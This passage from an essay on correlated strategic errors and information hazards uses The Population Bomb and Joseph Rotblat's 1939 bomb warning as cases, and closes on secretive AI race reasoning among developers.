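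The argument about distance applies to recommendations but not to dangerous information. The foundation's trustees can reject a mistaken recommendation for a campaign before anyone runs it, but a reader can use a dangerous idea the day the foundation publishes it, and no later correction will remove it.

A general error in recommendations can misdirect many projects at once. Suppose 20 organisations each choose their own approach, and each has a 30% chance of being wrong. On average six will be wrong, but the chance that all 20 are wrong is less than one in a billion. Now suppose they all follow one well-researched strategy with a 10% chance of being wrong. The average falls to two, but the chance that all 20 are wrong rises to 10%. If five of them chose independently instead, the average would be three, and the chance that all 20 are wrong would fall to about one in 4,000. So it may be worth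 keeping a few sceptics even when most organisations should follow the research.

Having time to correct strategic errors helps only if people look for them. If these errors had to get past a tactics researcher, a grantmaker and a project manager, and each caught half the errors that reached them, only one in eight would survive. But their job is usually to carry out the plan well, and if they take its goal as given, they may never ask whether the goal is wrong.

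### Warnings that may have backfired

80,000 Hours gives a discouraging example from before macrostrategy existed as a field. Paul Ehrlich's 1968 book *The Population Bomb* warned of imminent global famine. President Nixon later signed a law creating a commission on population growth. In many Indian states, people had to be sterilised to obtain water, electricity, ration cards or medical care, and China introduced its one-child policy. 80,000 Hours considers the fears wildly overblown and the measures unnecessary and often very harmful.

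The policies and the harm are real, but the book's part in them is much less certain. 80,000 Hours says the book helped to motivate the policies, but it doesn't cite an official who credited the book, in the way that Senator Nunn credited the report on Soviet weapons. India's national family planning programme dates from 1952, so the book can't have started it, though it may have added to the pressure for harsher measures. China's policy came more than ten years after the book, so if the book did influence it, people had plenty of time to correct the error and failed to.

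The harm came from the remedies, and the book did not encourage the famine it warned about. The forecast is closer to strategic confusion on a very large scale. It was false, so it was not an information hazard in Bostrom's sense, which covers only true information.

A case from nuclear physics better illustrates the fear of self-fulfilling warnings. In 1939 Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium might make an enormously powerful bomb possible, and he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on such a bomb and confided in colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues write that he triggered Britain's bomb project. This probably overstates his role, because the British government set up its committee on the bomb after two other physicists, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, wrote a memorandum in March 1940. Other scientists were doing experiments like Rotblat's,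 so somebody would probably have raised the alarm without him.

It is clearer that fear of a German bomb changed Rotblat's own decision. He later left the Manhattan Project, believing that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

One participant in discussions about AI has reported hearing similar reasoning: others will soon build dangerous AI, so careful people must build it first and discuss their strategy in private. A reader who thought this description unfair to one organisation agreed that it might fit some people in the field. If their fear of rivals is exaggerated, keeping the discussion private makes it less likely that someone better informed will correct them.
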